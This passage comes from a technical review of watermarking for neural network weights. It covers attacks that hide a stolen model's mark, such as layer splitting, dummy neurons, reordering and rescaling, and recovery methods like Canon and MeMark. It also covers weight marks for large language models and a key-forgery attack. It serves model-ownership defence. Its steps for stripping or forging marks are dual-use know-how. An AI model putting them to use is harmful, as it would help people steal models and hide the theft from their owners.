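Owners can also hide a mark from statistical detectors. Wang and Kerschbaum's RIGA includes a hiding step that kept a trained detector's accuracy close to chance, and *DICTION* (2022) reports that its activation mark resisted a detector trained on 700 marked and 700 unmarked networks. Neither result covers frequency analysis, which DeepEclipse uses to look for a mark. If that analysis finds nothing, DeepEclipse alters every layer, and Pegoraro and colleagues give no accuracy figures for that case.

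### Thirteen schemes on two small networks

Pegoraro and colleagues tested 13 schemes. They tested eight on the fully connected layers of a small network that recognizes MNIST's handwritten digits and ten on the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with five tested on both. The table gives half of the 18 results. "No reading" means that the verifier's procedure could not produce a message.

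| Mark | Layer | Similarity before | After basic attack | After stronger attack | Accuracy before and after stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights, random key | Convolutional | 99.9% | No reading | 41.3% | 91.9%, 89.8% |
| Weights, learned reader (RIGA) | Convolutional | 100% | No reading | No reading | 89.4%, 86.7% |
| Largest weights only | Convolutional | 100% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 93.3%, 93.1% |
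| QR code in a pruning mask | Convolutional | 100% | No reading | 31.3% | 93.7%, 92.8% |
| Reversible mark by Guan and colleagues | Convolutional | 89.7% | 36.6% | 24.9% | 91.1%, 87.4% |
| Average activations (DeepSigns) | Fully connected | 100% | No reading | 43.8% | 96.9%, 96.4% |
| Selected weights, by Feng and Zhang | Fully connected | 98.4% | 42.1% | 44.6% | 91.4%, 88.7% |
| Selected weights, by Kuribayashi and colleagues | Fully connected | 98.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 98.3%, 98.1% |
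| NeuNAC | Fully connected | 100% | 51.2% | 48.1% | 99.6%, 97.8% |

The basic attack never changed accuracy, and in 11 of the 18 cases the verifier could not get a reading afterward. The stronger attack lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.7 percentage points; Pegoraro and colleagues round the largest loss to 4%. Even a loss of 1.8 points means more than five times as many misread digits for NeuNAC's network. Both networks are small by current standards, and removing a ReLU from a larger one might lower accuracy more.

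Two of the 13 schemes are poor evidence of the attack's power, because breaking their marks reveals that someone has tampered with the network. NeuNAC is a "fragile" mark, designed to break for this purpose, and Guan and colleagues also designed theirs to detect alterations.

Pegoraro and colleagues describe the remaining similarity as random guessing, but all 16 readings after the stronger attack are below 50%, which would happen by chance once in 65,536 tries. The verifier's program may have counted missing bits as wrong, or the attack may have partly inverted some messages. The difference matters to a thief because an inverted message could still be evidence of copying. An unrelated network would match 12 or fewer bits of a 64-bit message (19%) less than once in a million tries.

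### What a verifier with the reference copy could do

The active verifier in these experiments was much weaker than the one in the definition. For fully connected layers, this verifier reshaped the altered weights to the size the key expected and read them. Pegoraro and colleagues mention a verifier who uses the original weights W to work out H from HW, but report no test of one. They also suggest, but didn't test, that the thief could respond by inserting more layers, including a decoy that makes the verifier find the identity matrix too early.

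A verifier with a reference copy can check the suspect network without knowing H. Since (W₂H⁺)(HW) = W₂W, the verifier can multiply the suspect network's neighboring layers, multiply the corresponding layers of the reference copy, and compare the products. The products should match whatever H the thief chose, even if the thief added decoys, as long as these are purely linear layers that multiply out to the same result. The products from an unrelated network would not be expected to match. This check can show that the suspect network derives from the reference copy, but it does not recover the message.

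If the marked layer has more inputs than neurons, the verifier can restore it by working out H. Suppose the layer has 512 inputs and 128 neurons. Each row of HW is a mixture of the 128 original rows, so the verifier can find the proportions of each mixture from the weights for 128 inputs and use them to predict the weights for the other 384. If the predictions are right, the layer is a copy, and the verifier can undo H and apply the key.

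In the small network, a verifier who skipped the prediction and solved for H could "restore" the marked layer from any network, but would be reading the message from the reference copy. This is possible because three neurons have only two inputs each, so their weights can be combined to produce any pair of numbers.

The nearest published test is in *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026). They mark spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and fire when the total passes a threshold. Each bit of the mark depends on whether a chosen neuron is above or below its threshold at a chosen moment. Splitting a layer caused no errors because the mark is in the neuron's total, which forms after the split. When they also duplicated and reordered the channels, 56% of the bits were wrong, but matching the channels to the retained copy brought the error back to zero. An unrelated network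 still had 53% of the bits wrong after the same treatment. When they combined reordering with fine-tuning or pruning, matching left at most 3.1% of the bits wrong. They did not test merged layers with a missing activation function. Jiang and colleagues, who also expect a verifier to have a clean reference model in most cases, tested recovery only from added neurons.

### Compared with dummy neurons

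Pegoraro and colleagues argue that an active verifier could easily find dummy neurons by comparing the altered network with the original. This is a fair point, but the same comparison also exposes split layers. They also say that adding dummy neurons requires the thief to build a new model and that DeepEclipse does not, although DeepEclipse changes the model's structure when it splits a layer.

| Change | Same outputs? | Added weights | What an inspector might notice |
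|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dummy neurons | Yes | About 10% | Little, if the thief disguises and shuffles them |
| Split layer | Yes | More than double for a square layer | An extra layer, perhaps with no activation function |
| Split and merged layer | No | In proportion to the added width | A missing activation function |
| Ring of zeros | Yes | 178% for a 3 × 3 kernel | The zeros |
| Ring of noise | No | 178% for a 3 × 3 kernel | Small, nearly constant values around each kernel |

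The extra weights had little effect on speed. A test run on ResNet-18 took 1.24 seconds before the attacks, 1.31 after the basic one, and 1.21 after the stronger one. Pegoraro and colleagues attribute the slight speedup to a smaller H. But if H has fewer rows than the layer has neurons, no H⁺ can undo it completely, so any such speedup comes with further errors.

Disguised dummy neurons seem the better choice for a thief who expects an inspection, because they leave every output unchanged and produce fewer visible traces. Merging has one advantage, which is that the original neurons' activations no longer appear anywhere in the network, so a verifier cannot match them one by one.

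### What to do after a failed reading

Both attacks depend heavily on the verifier giving up. The owner's verification protocol should therefore treat a test that ends in an error as unfinished, and a reading near 50% as a reason to inspect the network. The owner should ask for access to the whole network from the start, because a verifier who receives only the layer named in the key cannot multiply it by the neighboring layers.

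The verifier can begin with repairs that need no reference copy, such as multiplying together neighboring layers that have no activation function between them and trying every position of the original kernel inside an enlarged one. If the key still fails, the verifier can compare the suspect network with the reference copy, which the owner should have registered along with the key. The protocol should list the permitted repairs in advance, because each one, like each extra key, gives an unrelated network another chance to match. Trying nine kernel positions can make a false match up to nine times as likely.

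The verifier should also run the same repairs on unrelated networks and report those results next to the suspect network's. If the suspect network does no better than the unrelated ones, the verifier has found no evidence of copying, and the case can reasonably end there.

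## Recovering the mark from a restructured network

A verifier who suspects that a network contains dummy neurons can try to remove them before reading the mark. Yan and colleagues tested this defense against their own attack and considered three kinds of verifier. The first knows that the thief may have added neurons but not how. A skilled verifier knows the whole attack but has no copy of the original network, as is common under existing watermarking protocols. A fully informed verifier knows the whole attack and has a copy.

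### Searching for unusual neurons

The verifier who knows least can only look for neurons with unusual weights. Yan and colleagues combined each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one list and applied two methods that others had developed for detecting hidden triggers. One method divides a layer's neurons into clusters and treats the unusual cluster as dummies. The other finds the directions in which the weights vary most and flags neurons with extreme values along them. Both methods detected dummies with zero weights more easily than other dummies. Split neurons were harder to detect than cliques because their weights have the same distribution as those of the original neurons.

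This is not much help, since a verifier can find zero weights without any statistics. Searching for outliers can also delete original neurons by mistake, as trimming by size does.

### Merging proportional neurons

The skilled verifier can use the structure of the attack. Neurons in a clique, and copies of a split neuron, have the same incoming weights except for a scaling factor. Suppose the thief splits the small network's second neuron, adds a clique, rescales some neurons and shuffles the layer:

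| Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | Third neuron |
| (1, 2) | 3 | Clique |
| (0.4, −0.2) | 5 | First neuron, rescaled |
| (−1, 3) | 5 | Copy of the second neuron |
| (2, 4) | −1.5 | Clique, rescaled |
| (−2, 6) | −1.5 | Copy of the second neuron, rescaled |

The outputs are still 3 for the input (1, 1) and 5 for (0, 1).

The verifier divides each neuron's incoming weights by their length and multiplies its outgoing weight by that length. The neurons (1, 2) and (2, 4) now have identical incoming weights, as do (−1, 3) and (−2, 6). The verifier merges each pair into one neuron by adding the outgoing weights. The clique's outgoing weights add up to zero, so the verifier deletes it. The outgoing weights of the second neuron's two copies add up to 6.32. Three neurons remain, with outgoing weights −1.41, 2.24 and 6.32, and the network's outputs have not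 changed.

In a deeper network, the verifier has to work from the first hidden layer to the last, because the thief disguised the later groups by splitting neurons in earlier layers. In the earlier example, two clique neurons had the incoming weights (4, −3, 2) and (−1, 2, 2). Once the verifier merges the two copies in the layer before, the first two weights in each list add up to 1, and both neurons have the weights (1, 2) again. The same merging should expose disguised kernels. If one copy's ring has a 7 where the other's has a −7, merging them leaves a zero there, and the verifier can cut off the ring.

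Yan and colleagues report that this procedure removed all the dummy neurons but recovered none of the nine marks. With error rates rescaled so that the limit for every scheme is 50%, the errors ranged from 51.79% for the scheme that reads only the largest weights to 62.37% for the one that uses the signs of normalization scales. Undoing the rescaling gives between 38% and 53% wrong bits. The QR code in the pruning mask had the fewest wrong bits but also the strictest limit.

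They attribute the failure to the lost scale, since the verifier doesn't know which factors the thief used, but the lost order of the neurons explains more. In their own 2022 tests, rescaling by positive factors caused no errors in the normalization signs, the pruning mask or the captioning network's hidden state, yet all three marks failed here, so the lost scale can't be the whole explanation. Merging leaves the surviving neurons wherever the thief's shuffle put them, and reordering damages all nine marks.

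The small network has the same problem. Its key now gives 0011 instead of 0110. Even if the verifier learned the right scales but not the order, the outgoing weights would be −1, 1 and 2, and the message would still be 0011.

The verifier can use the reference copy to find each neuron's original position and scale. The merged neuron with outgoing weight 2.24 has incoming weights that point in the same direction as those of the first reference neuron, (2, −1), so it belongs in first place. The reference neuron's incoming weights have a length of 2.24, so the verifier multiplies the merged neuron's incoming weights by 2.24 and divides its outgoing weight by the same number. This restores the incoming weights to (2, −1) and the outgoing weight to 1. Doing the same for the other two neurons restores the full set of outgoing weights, 1, 2 and −1, and the message 0110. Yan and colleagues accept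 that a fully informed verifier can recover the mark this way with some computation, but they give no measurements and leave better methods to later work.

### How Canon removes the added channels

In March 2026, Jiang and colleagues presented Canon, a recovery method they describe as the first to undo the damage completely. Canon also merges and deletes redundant neurons, but finds them mainly by how they respond to inputs.

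Canon first traces how data flows through the network and lists, for each layer, all the later layers that use its output. It then runs the network on a fixed set of probe inputs and records each channel's average activation on each probe, after any normalization and ReLU. For each probe, a channel gets a 1 if it is active and a 0 otherwise. These bits, in order, form the channel's signature, and Canon groups channels that have the same signature.

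For the probes (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the activations of the six neurons in the table, from top to bottom, are (2, 1, 1), (3, 2, 1), (0.2, 0, 0.4), (2, 3, 0), (6, 4, 2) and (4, 6, 0). Their signatures are 111, 111, 101, 110, 111 and 110. The two copies of the second neuron form their own group, but the original third neuron is in the same group as the clique.

Canon separates them with a proportionality test. Within each group, it estimates the ratio between two channels as the median over the probes, then checks that the activations fit this ratio within a small tolerance. The clique's activations, (3, 2, 1) and (6, 4, 2), have a ratio of 2 on every probe. Dividing (3, 2, 1) by the third neuron's activations, (2, 1, 1), gives 1.5, 2 and 1, so the third neuron stays separate. Canon also requires the incoming weights to be proportional.

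For each set of proportional channels, Canon then multiplies every channel's outgoing weights by that channel's ratio to one chosen representative and adds the results. For the clique, the sum is 3 + 2·(−1.5) = 0, so Canon removes both neurons. For the copies of the second neuron, it is 5 + 2·(−1.5) = 2, so Canon keeps one copy and gives it the outgoing weight 2. When several later layers take input from the same channels, Canon deletes a set only if its contributions cancel in all of them, because a set that cancels in one branch may still affect another.

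Finally, Canon rewrites the later layers. It records how it handled each channel in a matrix M, with one row for each channel in the enlarged layer and one column for each channel it keeps. It then replaces the weights W of every layer that takes those channels as input with WM. In the example, M has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Multiplying the outgoing weights (−1, 3, 5, 5, −1.5, −1.5) by M gives (−1, 5, 2). The thief used the same rule to add the channels, but with a matrix that widens the layer rather than shrinking it.

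When a ResNet adds the outputs of two branches, Canon gives both branches the same layout. When an Inception network or a DenseNet joins outputs end to end, each branch can have its own matrix, and Canon places these matrices along the diagonal of a larger one. Canon does not merge the outputs of grouped convolutions, which process their channels in separate sets, and it stops at any operation it can't rewrite safely.

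### Four networks and nine schemes

Jiang and colleagues tested Canon on the networks from their attack experiments (ResNet-18, EfficientNet, Inception-V3 and DenseNet), each marked with all nine schemes and enlarged by 20% or 50%. The five attacks used zero weights, cliques, splits and two kinds of mixed sequence. Recovery did not change the accuracy of any network.

Jiang and colleagues also ran Canon on marked networks that nobody had attacked. It removed no weights and did not change the shape of any of the 319 layers in the four designs. The readings changed slightly in a few cases, by up to five bits out of 128 for the pruning mask in EfficientNet. They attributed these differences to noise in the reading.

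Recovery usually took around ten seconds, and mostly well under a minute, on a server with two V100 graphics processors. Mixed sequences took longest, especially with 50% added channels. More probes also increase the time. So do large groups, because Canon compares every pair of channels in a group. These times hardly matter for a check that happens once per dispute.

These tests used a weaker attack than the 2022 study, whose attack shuffled every layer and multiplied weights by up to 65,536. Here the attack applied a random reordering and scaling factors between 0.6 and 1.4 at one selected place in the network. Larger factors shouldn't affect a test based on ratios, but shuffling every layer would make it harder to restore the channel order.

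### What the perfect recovery rate measures

In the small network, Canon leaves the neurons (1, 1), (0.4, −0.2) and (−1, 3), with outgoing weights −1, 5 and 2. The dummy neurons are gone, but the remaining neurons are still out of order and one has the wrong scale, so extracting the mark with the key gives 0111, which is not yet the correct mark.

The reported 100% recovery comes from the next step, in which the verifier compares the marked layers with a clean reference copy. For each recovered channel and each reference channel, the verifier computes

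R = ‖w_recovered − w_reference‖ / ‖w_reference‖,

which is the length of the difference between their incoming weights as a share of the reference weights' length. The verifier repeatedly pairs off the two closest unmatched channels. The network passes if even the worst pair is within the tolerance. All tests passed, and in a closer look at ResNet-18 the largest difference was zero to four decimal places, so the choice of tolerance made no difference.

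The description of this check seems incomplete. As described, the check pairs only a layer's output channels. Uchida's verifier averages over those channels, so their order doesn't affect the reading. If the recovered layer had differed from the reference only in that order, Uchida's mark would have been readable without the reference. But without the reference, the reading matched only 43% to 60% of the bits. The verifier must also have restored the order of the layer's inputs, or the program reads Uchida's mark differently from the original scheme.

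A network that passes matches the reference, so its reported similarity always equals that of the clean network, and reading the message afterward adds no independent evidence. For RIGA, the scheme with a learned reader, the similarity on ResNet-18 is 97.66% instead of 100% because the clean network already had three wrong bits.

Jiang and colleagues also report fallback scores, which the verifier gets by reading the cleaned network without aligning it to the reference. The table gives these similarity scores for ResNet-18 with 20% added channels. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the thief did no deliberate shuffling or rescaling.

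| Mark | Shuffled and rescaled, all five attacks | Zero weights or clique only | Split only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights, random key | 43–60% | 100% | 58% |
| Weights, learned reader (RIGA) | 98–99% | 97% | 97% |
| Signs of normalization scales | 48–52% | 100% | 63% |
| Largest weights only | 50–52% | 51% | 55% |
| QR code in a pruning mask | 48–50% | 51–57% | 55% |
| Average activations (DeepSigns) | 45–50% | 100% | 59% |
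| Captioning scheme (IPR-IC) | 46–53% | 93% | 55% |
| Private passport | 36–61% | 100% | 58% |
| Passport with separate averages | 46–61% | 100% | 59% |

After shuffling and rescaling, eight of the nine marks stay near chance. Jiang and colleagues write that the fallback scores typically improve on the readings from the attacked network. For these eight marks on ResNet-18, the fallback scores were better in 18 of 40 cases and worse in 21, about what we would expect from random readings.

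The test without shuffling explains most of this. If the thief only adds neurons with zero weights or cliques, deleting them leaves the original channels where they were, and the verifier recovers five marks perfectly without a reference copy. So Canon finds the right channels, and their order and scale keep the marks unreadable in shuffled networks. Splits are harder to undo even without a shuffle, because the verifier has to keep one of several equivalent copies, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this choice can renumber the channels. They don't explain why the marks in the largest weights and the pruning mask stay near chance in every column.

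RIGA looks like the exception, but its result needs a control. Across all the networks, its fallback score was between 90% and 100% in 59 of 60 tests, and the remaining score, 49%, may be a misprint for 99%. High scores on shuffled channels are surprising, because reordering alone made a third of RIGA's bits wrong in the 2022 study. Perhaps the milder shuffle left the marked layer unchanged, or perhaps the reader returns the owner's message whatever weights it receives. Wang and Kerschbaum trained their reader on unmarked networks to prevent that behaviour. Jiang and colleagues do not report what their reader returns for an unrelated network. Until someone checks, RIGA's high scores are weak evidence that a mark can survive without a reference.

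### What the mark adds to a reference match

Other ways of restoring the order also depend on something the owner stored. Li and colleagues' alignment method compares neurons with codes fixed when the owner embedded the mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme that restores the order of the embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, by finding the most similar weights in the original model.

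If a verifier can match a suspect network to the reference copy channel by channel, the match is evidence of copying. Two separately trained networks would not agree to four decimal places in hundreds of channels. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares models without using any mark. Its first family of tests calculates how likely two models' weights and activations would be to resemble each other this closely if their training had started from independent random weights. The tests do this by simulating equally likely alternative versions of each model. Among 210 pairs of 21 openly available models, they identified every pair that was not independent.

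Those tests rely on assumptions about the models' design and training. A second test compares the two models' hidden activations instead, so it still works when a model has been deliberately disguised or its architecture has been changed. Unlike them, it does not give exact probabilities, although in experiments its results behaved as if they were exact. It can also identify which parts of the two models are related, which would help if a thief had reused only some of the layers.

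A mark that can be read only after matching a network to a reference adds little evidence about whether the network is a copy, but it has other uses. A match shows that two networks are related, but not who owns them or which came first. If the owner and the accused both adapted the same public network, their networks will match in many layers although neither copied the other. A message that the owner embedded after the adaptation should be missing from the accused's network. Embedding a different message in each customer's copy can also show which customer's copy was leaked.

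The verifier must read the message from the suspect's weights, using the reference only to decide where each neuron belongs and how to scale it. A verifier who replaced the suspect's weights with the matching ones from the reference would find the owner's message every time. The two procedures give the same result for exact copies, but when the thief has retrained the network, only the first can reveal errors in the message, which indicate how much of the mark survived.

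### Matching by behavior in spiking networks

Riaño and colleagues published MeMark, a watermark for spiking networks, in August 2026. In its structural tests, the verifier first runs ordinary, non-secret inputs through the suspect network and the released copy, and pairs channels that respond alike. The verifier uses the secret key only after this pairing, with the key's positions translated to the channels' new locations.

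Reordering the channels of a 128-channel recurrent network made 43.8% of the watermark's bits wrong while changing the outputs by at most 0.0000029. Matching took about 13 seconds and corrected every bit. Even when the thief also fine-tuned the network for 100 steps or pruned 90% of its weights, at most one of the 32 bits was wrong after matching.

The largest test used SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with 215 million weights. Riaño and colleagues embedded 20 different 64-bit messages, each in a separate copy of the model, and required at least 51 matching bits to pass. Before the reordering, between 55 and 62 bits matched. Afterward, only 28 to 38 did, and none passed. Matching the reordered models to the released copies restored the original scores exactly, and all 20 passed. If each bit independently had a 50% chance of matching, an unrelated key would reach 51 matches about once in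 a million tries.

In the test with duplicated channels, the thief in effect split every neuron. The verifier had to match 128 reference channels to 256 in the suspect network and still read every bit correctly. The same test included an unrelated network, the control missing from Canon's tests.

A MeMark watermark is easier to recover here than a weight-based one. Each of its bits depends on a neuron's internal value, which is the same in both copies, so the verifier can use whichever copy matches. A mark in the outgoing weights, such as the small network's, depends on the sum over all the copies, so a verifier would first have to merge them, as Canon does, and then match the result to the reference. Combining the two methods in this way seems promising, but neither study tested it on a network that the thief had trained further.

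A thief who knows about the matching might try to make the channels harder to tell apart. Riaño and colleagues simulated this by training a network to reduce the differences between its channels' responses. The verifier still matched 98.4% of the channels and read every bit correctly, but the attack seems to have been too weak to show what a determined thief could do. It changed the network's loss, a measure of its errors on the task, by only 0.008, compared with 0.385 for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also did more harm to the watermark, lowering correct matches to 82.8% and causing a 3.1% bit error rate.

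### Obfuscation followed by training

The most important untested case is one in which a thief adds dummy neurons and then trains the enlarged network for a while. All the methods for removing dummy neurons depend on exact relationships, which training can destroy.

If a neuron is split into two copies with outgoing weights 5 and −3, the same training example pushes the copies' incoming weights in opposite directions, because the adjustment to a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight. After many steps, the copies' incoming weights are no longer proportional to each other. The skilled verifier's procedure fails first, because it merges only neurons whose normalized weights are identical. Canon allows a small tolerance, which might be enough for a short round of training, but a large tolerance would also merge original neurons that are merely similar.

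Canon's published tests would probably understate this problem even if Jiang and colleagues had added training. In their tests, the thief divides a split neuron's outgoing weight equally among its copies, so training would update all the copies in the same way and keep them nearly identical. Random shares, as in the 2023 attack, would make the copies diverge. Training can also make a dummy neuron with zero outgoing weights start to affect the network's output, because the neuron's activation produces a gradient that changes those weights.

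A thief who wants to avoid training can also use dummy neurons that are not proportional. Suppose the small network receives only inputs that are zero or positive, and the thief adds three neurons with incoming weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3) and outgoing weights 2, 2 and −2. Their weighted sums are never negative, so ReLU never changes them. The third neuron's activation is therefore always the sum of the other two, and the three contributions cancel. For the input (1, 1), they add up to 2·3 + 2·4 − 2·7 = 0. No two of these neurons are proportional, so a method that compares neurons in pairs would keep all three. A verifier with the reference copy could still find the three original neurons, then check that the remaining ones have no joint effect.

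Canon's tests also leave out several known attacks, including enlarging the kernels, flipping signs through normalization layers and merging layers as DeepEclipse does. Apart from SpikeGPT, the networks tested were small, and nobody has shown how matching errors would accumulate over the many layers of a large modern model. The claim that structural obfuscation is fully reversible therefore holds for exact obfuscation of the kinds tested, without retraining, when the verifier has a reference copy.

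### What an owner should store

The owner should keep the exact marked network that was released, or every released version if customers' copies carry different messages. A later version works less well because further training moves its weights away from those in the stolen copy. Storage costs little compared with training. SpikeGPT's file takes 862 megabytes, and a MeMark key takes about 1,600 bytes. Keeping only the key would save little space and lose the means of restoring the order.

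The owner's timestamped commitment should cover both the key and the marked file, as it does in Riaño and colleagues' work, so that the verifier can confirm that the owner hasn't replaced the file with one made to match the suspect model. The owner should also store the inputs used to match channels and the software that reads the mark, since the key is of little use without that software.

A thief who obtains the version of the network from just before the owner embedded the mark can compare it with the released network and reset the weights that changed most. Riaño and colleagues tried this on networks whose marks had an average bit error rate of 11.9%. Resetting 0.1% of the weights raised the error rate to 25.0% and increased the loss only from 4.428 to 4.430. When the thief had only the public network from which the owner had started, the same attack raised the error rate only to 15.6%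 and increased the loss to 4.496. An owner who still needs the unmarked version, for instance to make copies for new customers, should store it separately and never hand it over as the reference copy in a dispute.

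## Marking the weights of large language models

Large language models have billions of weights, while most image networks used to test watermarks have twenty million or fewer. Few organizations can afford to train a large language model once, let alone retrain it to mark each customer's copy. Most schemes for language models therefore edit the weights after training, and several make the same kinds of changes that a thief can use to disguise a copy.

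### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix gives each token a hidden vector of d numbers. In LLaMA-7B, d is 4,096. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each part computes a correction and adds it to the vector.

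Attention lets a token draw information from earlier tokens. Several attention heads run in parallel, each with a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K, a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. If we write hidden vectors as rows, the score between tokens x and y is the dot product of the query xW_Q and the key yW_K. The head uses these scores to take a weighted average of the values yW_V, then multiplies the result by W_O.

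The feed-forward part resembles the small network from earlier sections. A matrix W₁ feeds a wide layer of neurons, and W₂ turns their activations back into d numbers. Before each part, layer normalization divides the hidden vector by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Some versions subtract the average first.

### Changes that preserve a transformer's function

The table lists changes to the weights that leave every answer the same. Most come from *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, and *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds the one between the value and output matrices.

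| Change | How to make it | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder feed-forward neurons | Move the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂ together | None |
| Reorder the hidden vector | Move its entries the same way in every matrix | One order for the whole model, because every block adds to the same vector |
| Reorder attention heads | Move each head's four matrices together | Heads that share keys and values stay in one group |
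| Rescale a normalization layer | Multiply each scale by a factor and divide the matching row of the next matrices by it | None |
| Insert a matrix between query and key | Replace W_Q with W_QP and W_K with W_K(P⁻¹)ᵀ | Depends on how the model encodes position |
| Insert a matrix between value and output | Replace W_V with W_VC and W_O with C⁻¹W_O | None within a head |

Suppose a head has only two dimensions, the query is (1, 2) and the key is (2, 1). The score is 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. If P doubles the query's first number and halves its second, the query becomes (2, 1). The key changes in the opposite way and becomes (1, 2), so the score is still 4.

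This P fails in LLaMA and the many other models that use rotary position encoding. These models split queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. If the distance between two tokens produces a quarter turn, the original key becomes (−1, 2) and the score is 3, but the altered key becomes (−2, 1) and the score is −3. P preserves the scores only if it rotates and scales each pair as a whole, because two rotations give the same result in either order. In a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 64 angles and 64 scaling factors to choose, instead of 16,384 numbers.

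Both lists leave out rotating the hidden vector, which works in LLaMA because its normalization doesn't subtract the average and rotation doesn't change a vector's size. After moving the normalization scales into the next matrices, the thief can rotate the hidden vector through the whole model, instead of just reordering it, and undo the rotation at the output.

### Writing the mark as a choice among equivalent models

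*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* uses these changes to write a message. For each place in the model, the owner draws 256 random permutations in advance and numbers them from 0 to 255. Applying permutation 77 to the feed-forward neurons of one block writes the byte 77. If the owner also reorders the attention heads in this way, a model with 32 blocks holds 64 bytes.

To read a byte, the verifier applies each of the 256 permutations to the original matrix and picks the one whose result is closest to the suspect's matrix. The verifier therefore needs the unmarked original. The same procedure works with scaling factors or query-key matrices in place of permutations.

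The table gives results for LLaMA-7B from the quick reading, which compares only 100 rows of each matrix. A full reading takes about 20 minutes, and its result appears in brackets where it differs.

| Change used | Predicted tokens that differ | Bytes correct after rounding to 3 bits | After pruning 50% of weights | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 0.20% | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
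| Query-key matrices | 0.18% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Normalization scales | 0.24% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 1.77% | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

A few predictions differ because the model stores each weight in only 16 bits, so the changes introduce small rounding errors. The fine-tuning column comes from a single fine-tuned model, but the margin is wide, since even eight correct bytes out of 64 would match one of 100 customers by chance only about twice in 100 million tries. Writing the permutations into a model with 70 billion weights took 37 seconds without a graphics processor.

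A thief who knows the method can overwrite the message as easily as the owner wrote it, by applying new random changes of every type. The verifier can then still show that the model is a copy, but not whose copy it was. *Functional Invariants* and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the same work, both acknowledge this weakness.

Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, try to make the message harder to erase. They use only permutations and choose them with a Reed-Solomon code, an error-correcting code whose symbols are large numbers instead of bits. Only a tiny share of the possible permutations represent a symbol, so if someone reorders a place again, the verifier can nearly always detect the change and ignore that place. In their example,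 Llama 3.2-1B has 33 places for a permutation. The verifier can recover the identifier, one of 16.8 million possible, from a single intact place if it recognizes the other 32 as damaged.

That protects very well against a thief who alters only part of the model. But reordering has no downside for the thief, so one who knows about such marks has no reason to leave any part in its original order.

Luan and colleagues also improve how the watermark is read. The verifier pairs the columns of the suspect matrix with those of the original to minimize the total distance between them. They prove that this finds the right order if every column has moved by less than half the distance between the two closest original columns. Normalizing each row first cancels the rescaling of normalization layers. The verifier reads the order of the heads from the value matrices. Inserting a matrix between query and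 key doesn't affect these, but inserting one between value and output does, so comparing each head's product W_VW_O would be safer.

### Tying the mark to the query-key product

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* starts from a quantity that the thief's changes mostly leave alone. For a token with embedding vector e, consider the row

r = eW_QW_Kᵀ.

An inserted matrix cancels out, because eW_QPP⁻¹W_Kᵀ = eW_QW_Kᵀ. If the thief reorders the hidden vector, the entries of r move in the same way as those of e. (The published algorithm multiplies by e once more, which gives a single number per token, but its later steps need a row of d numbers. The row r fits those steps, so it is probably what the designers used.)

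The owner writes the mark into the embedding vectors of 50 tokens, without any training:

1. Choose t other tokens, between 5 and 20 of them, and compute the row r for each from the first block's matrices.
2. Shuffle the entries of each row with a secret permutation. Repeat until the last t columns form equations whose solution is not too sensitive to small errors.
3. Shuffle the embedding vector of each of the 50 tokens with its own secret permutation.
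4. Keep all but the last t entries of each vector, and solve for those t so that the vector's product with every row is zero.
5. Divide the solved entries by a large factor, such as 1,000, undo the shuffle, and store the vector.

For example, suppose t is 1, the shuffled row is (2, 1, 4) and the shuffled vector is (3, 2, 5). The owner replaces the 5 with a number z for which 2·3 + 1·2 + 4z = 0, so z is −2. With a factor of 10, the owner stores −0.2. A verifier with the key multiplies this by 10 to recover −2, then multiplies the row by the vector and gets zero.

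To check a suspect model, the verifier first restores the order of the hidden vector by comparing the model's embedding matrix with the original's. It then recomputes the rows, applies the secret shuffles and adds up the products for each token. Fine-tuning moves these sums away from zero, so the verifier compares each one with the sums from random shuffles. In the suggested setting, a token counts as a match if its sum is among the smallest 20%, and the mark counts as present if at least 30 of the 50 tokens match. A random key would pass about once in 1.4 billion tries if the tokens behaved independently.

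The designers tested Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, 78%, 100% and 100% of tokens matched, respectively, for t = 10, and 76%, 84% and 76% for t = 20. The lowest share, 76%, is 38 of 50 tokens, which is well above the limit. Longer marks never did better in these single-user tests, although the designers write that they usually do. Removing 10% of the neurons left detection near 100%. Detection fell with further pruning, but from about 30% the models also lost a lot of accuracy. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits had no effect on detection in the single-user version.

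The mark seems to do little harm to performance. Llama3-8B averaged 65.6% on ten benchmarks both with and without it. Phi3-4B scored about 1.5 points higher with the mark, and the gap was almost the same for every value of t, so the designers probably tested the unmarked model under different conditions.

The designers give an argument but no measurements for reordering, rescaling and inserted matrices. The algebra supports their argument for the changes they consider, which multiply a whole layer by one factor. It does not cover a thief who rescales each entry of a normalization layer differently, which alters r, or rotates the hidden vector, which no reordering can undo. The owner could handle both by including the normalization scales in the product and computing the rotation from the original embedding matrix.

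Forgery is a more serious problem. A random shuffle has a one in five chance of putting a token's sum among the smallest 20%. A forger who tries shuffles for one token at a time can therefore find a key that passes for all 50 tokens after about 250 tries, without changing the model. The designers consider only forgers who embed a second mark or compute a fake original. To prevent this attack, the owner needs to register the whole key in advance.

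### Marks in quantized models

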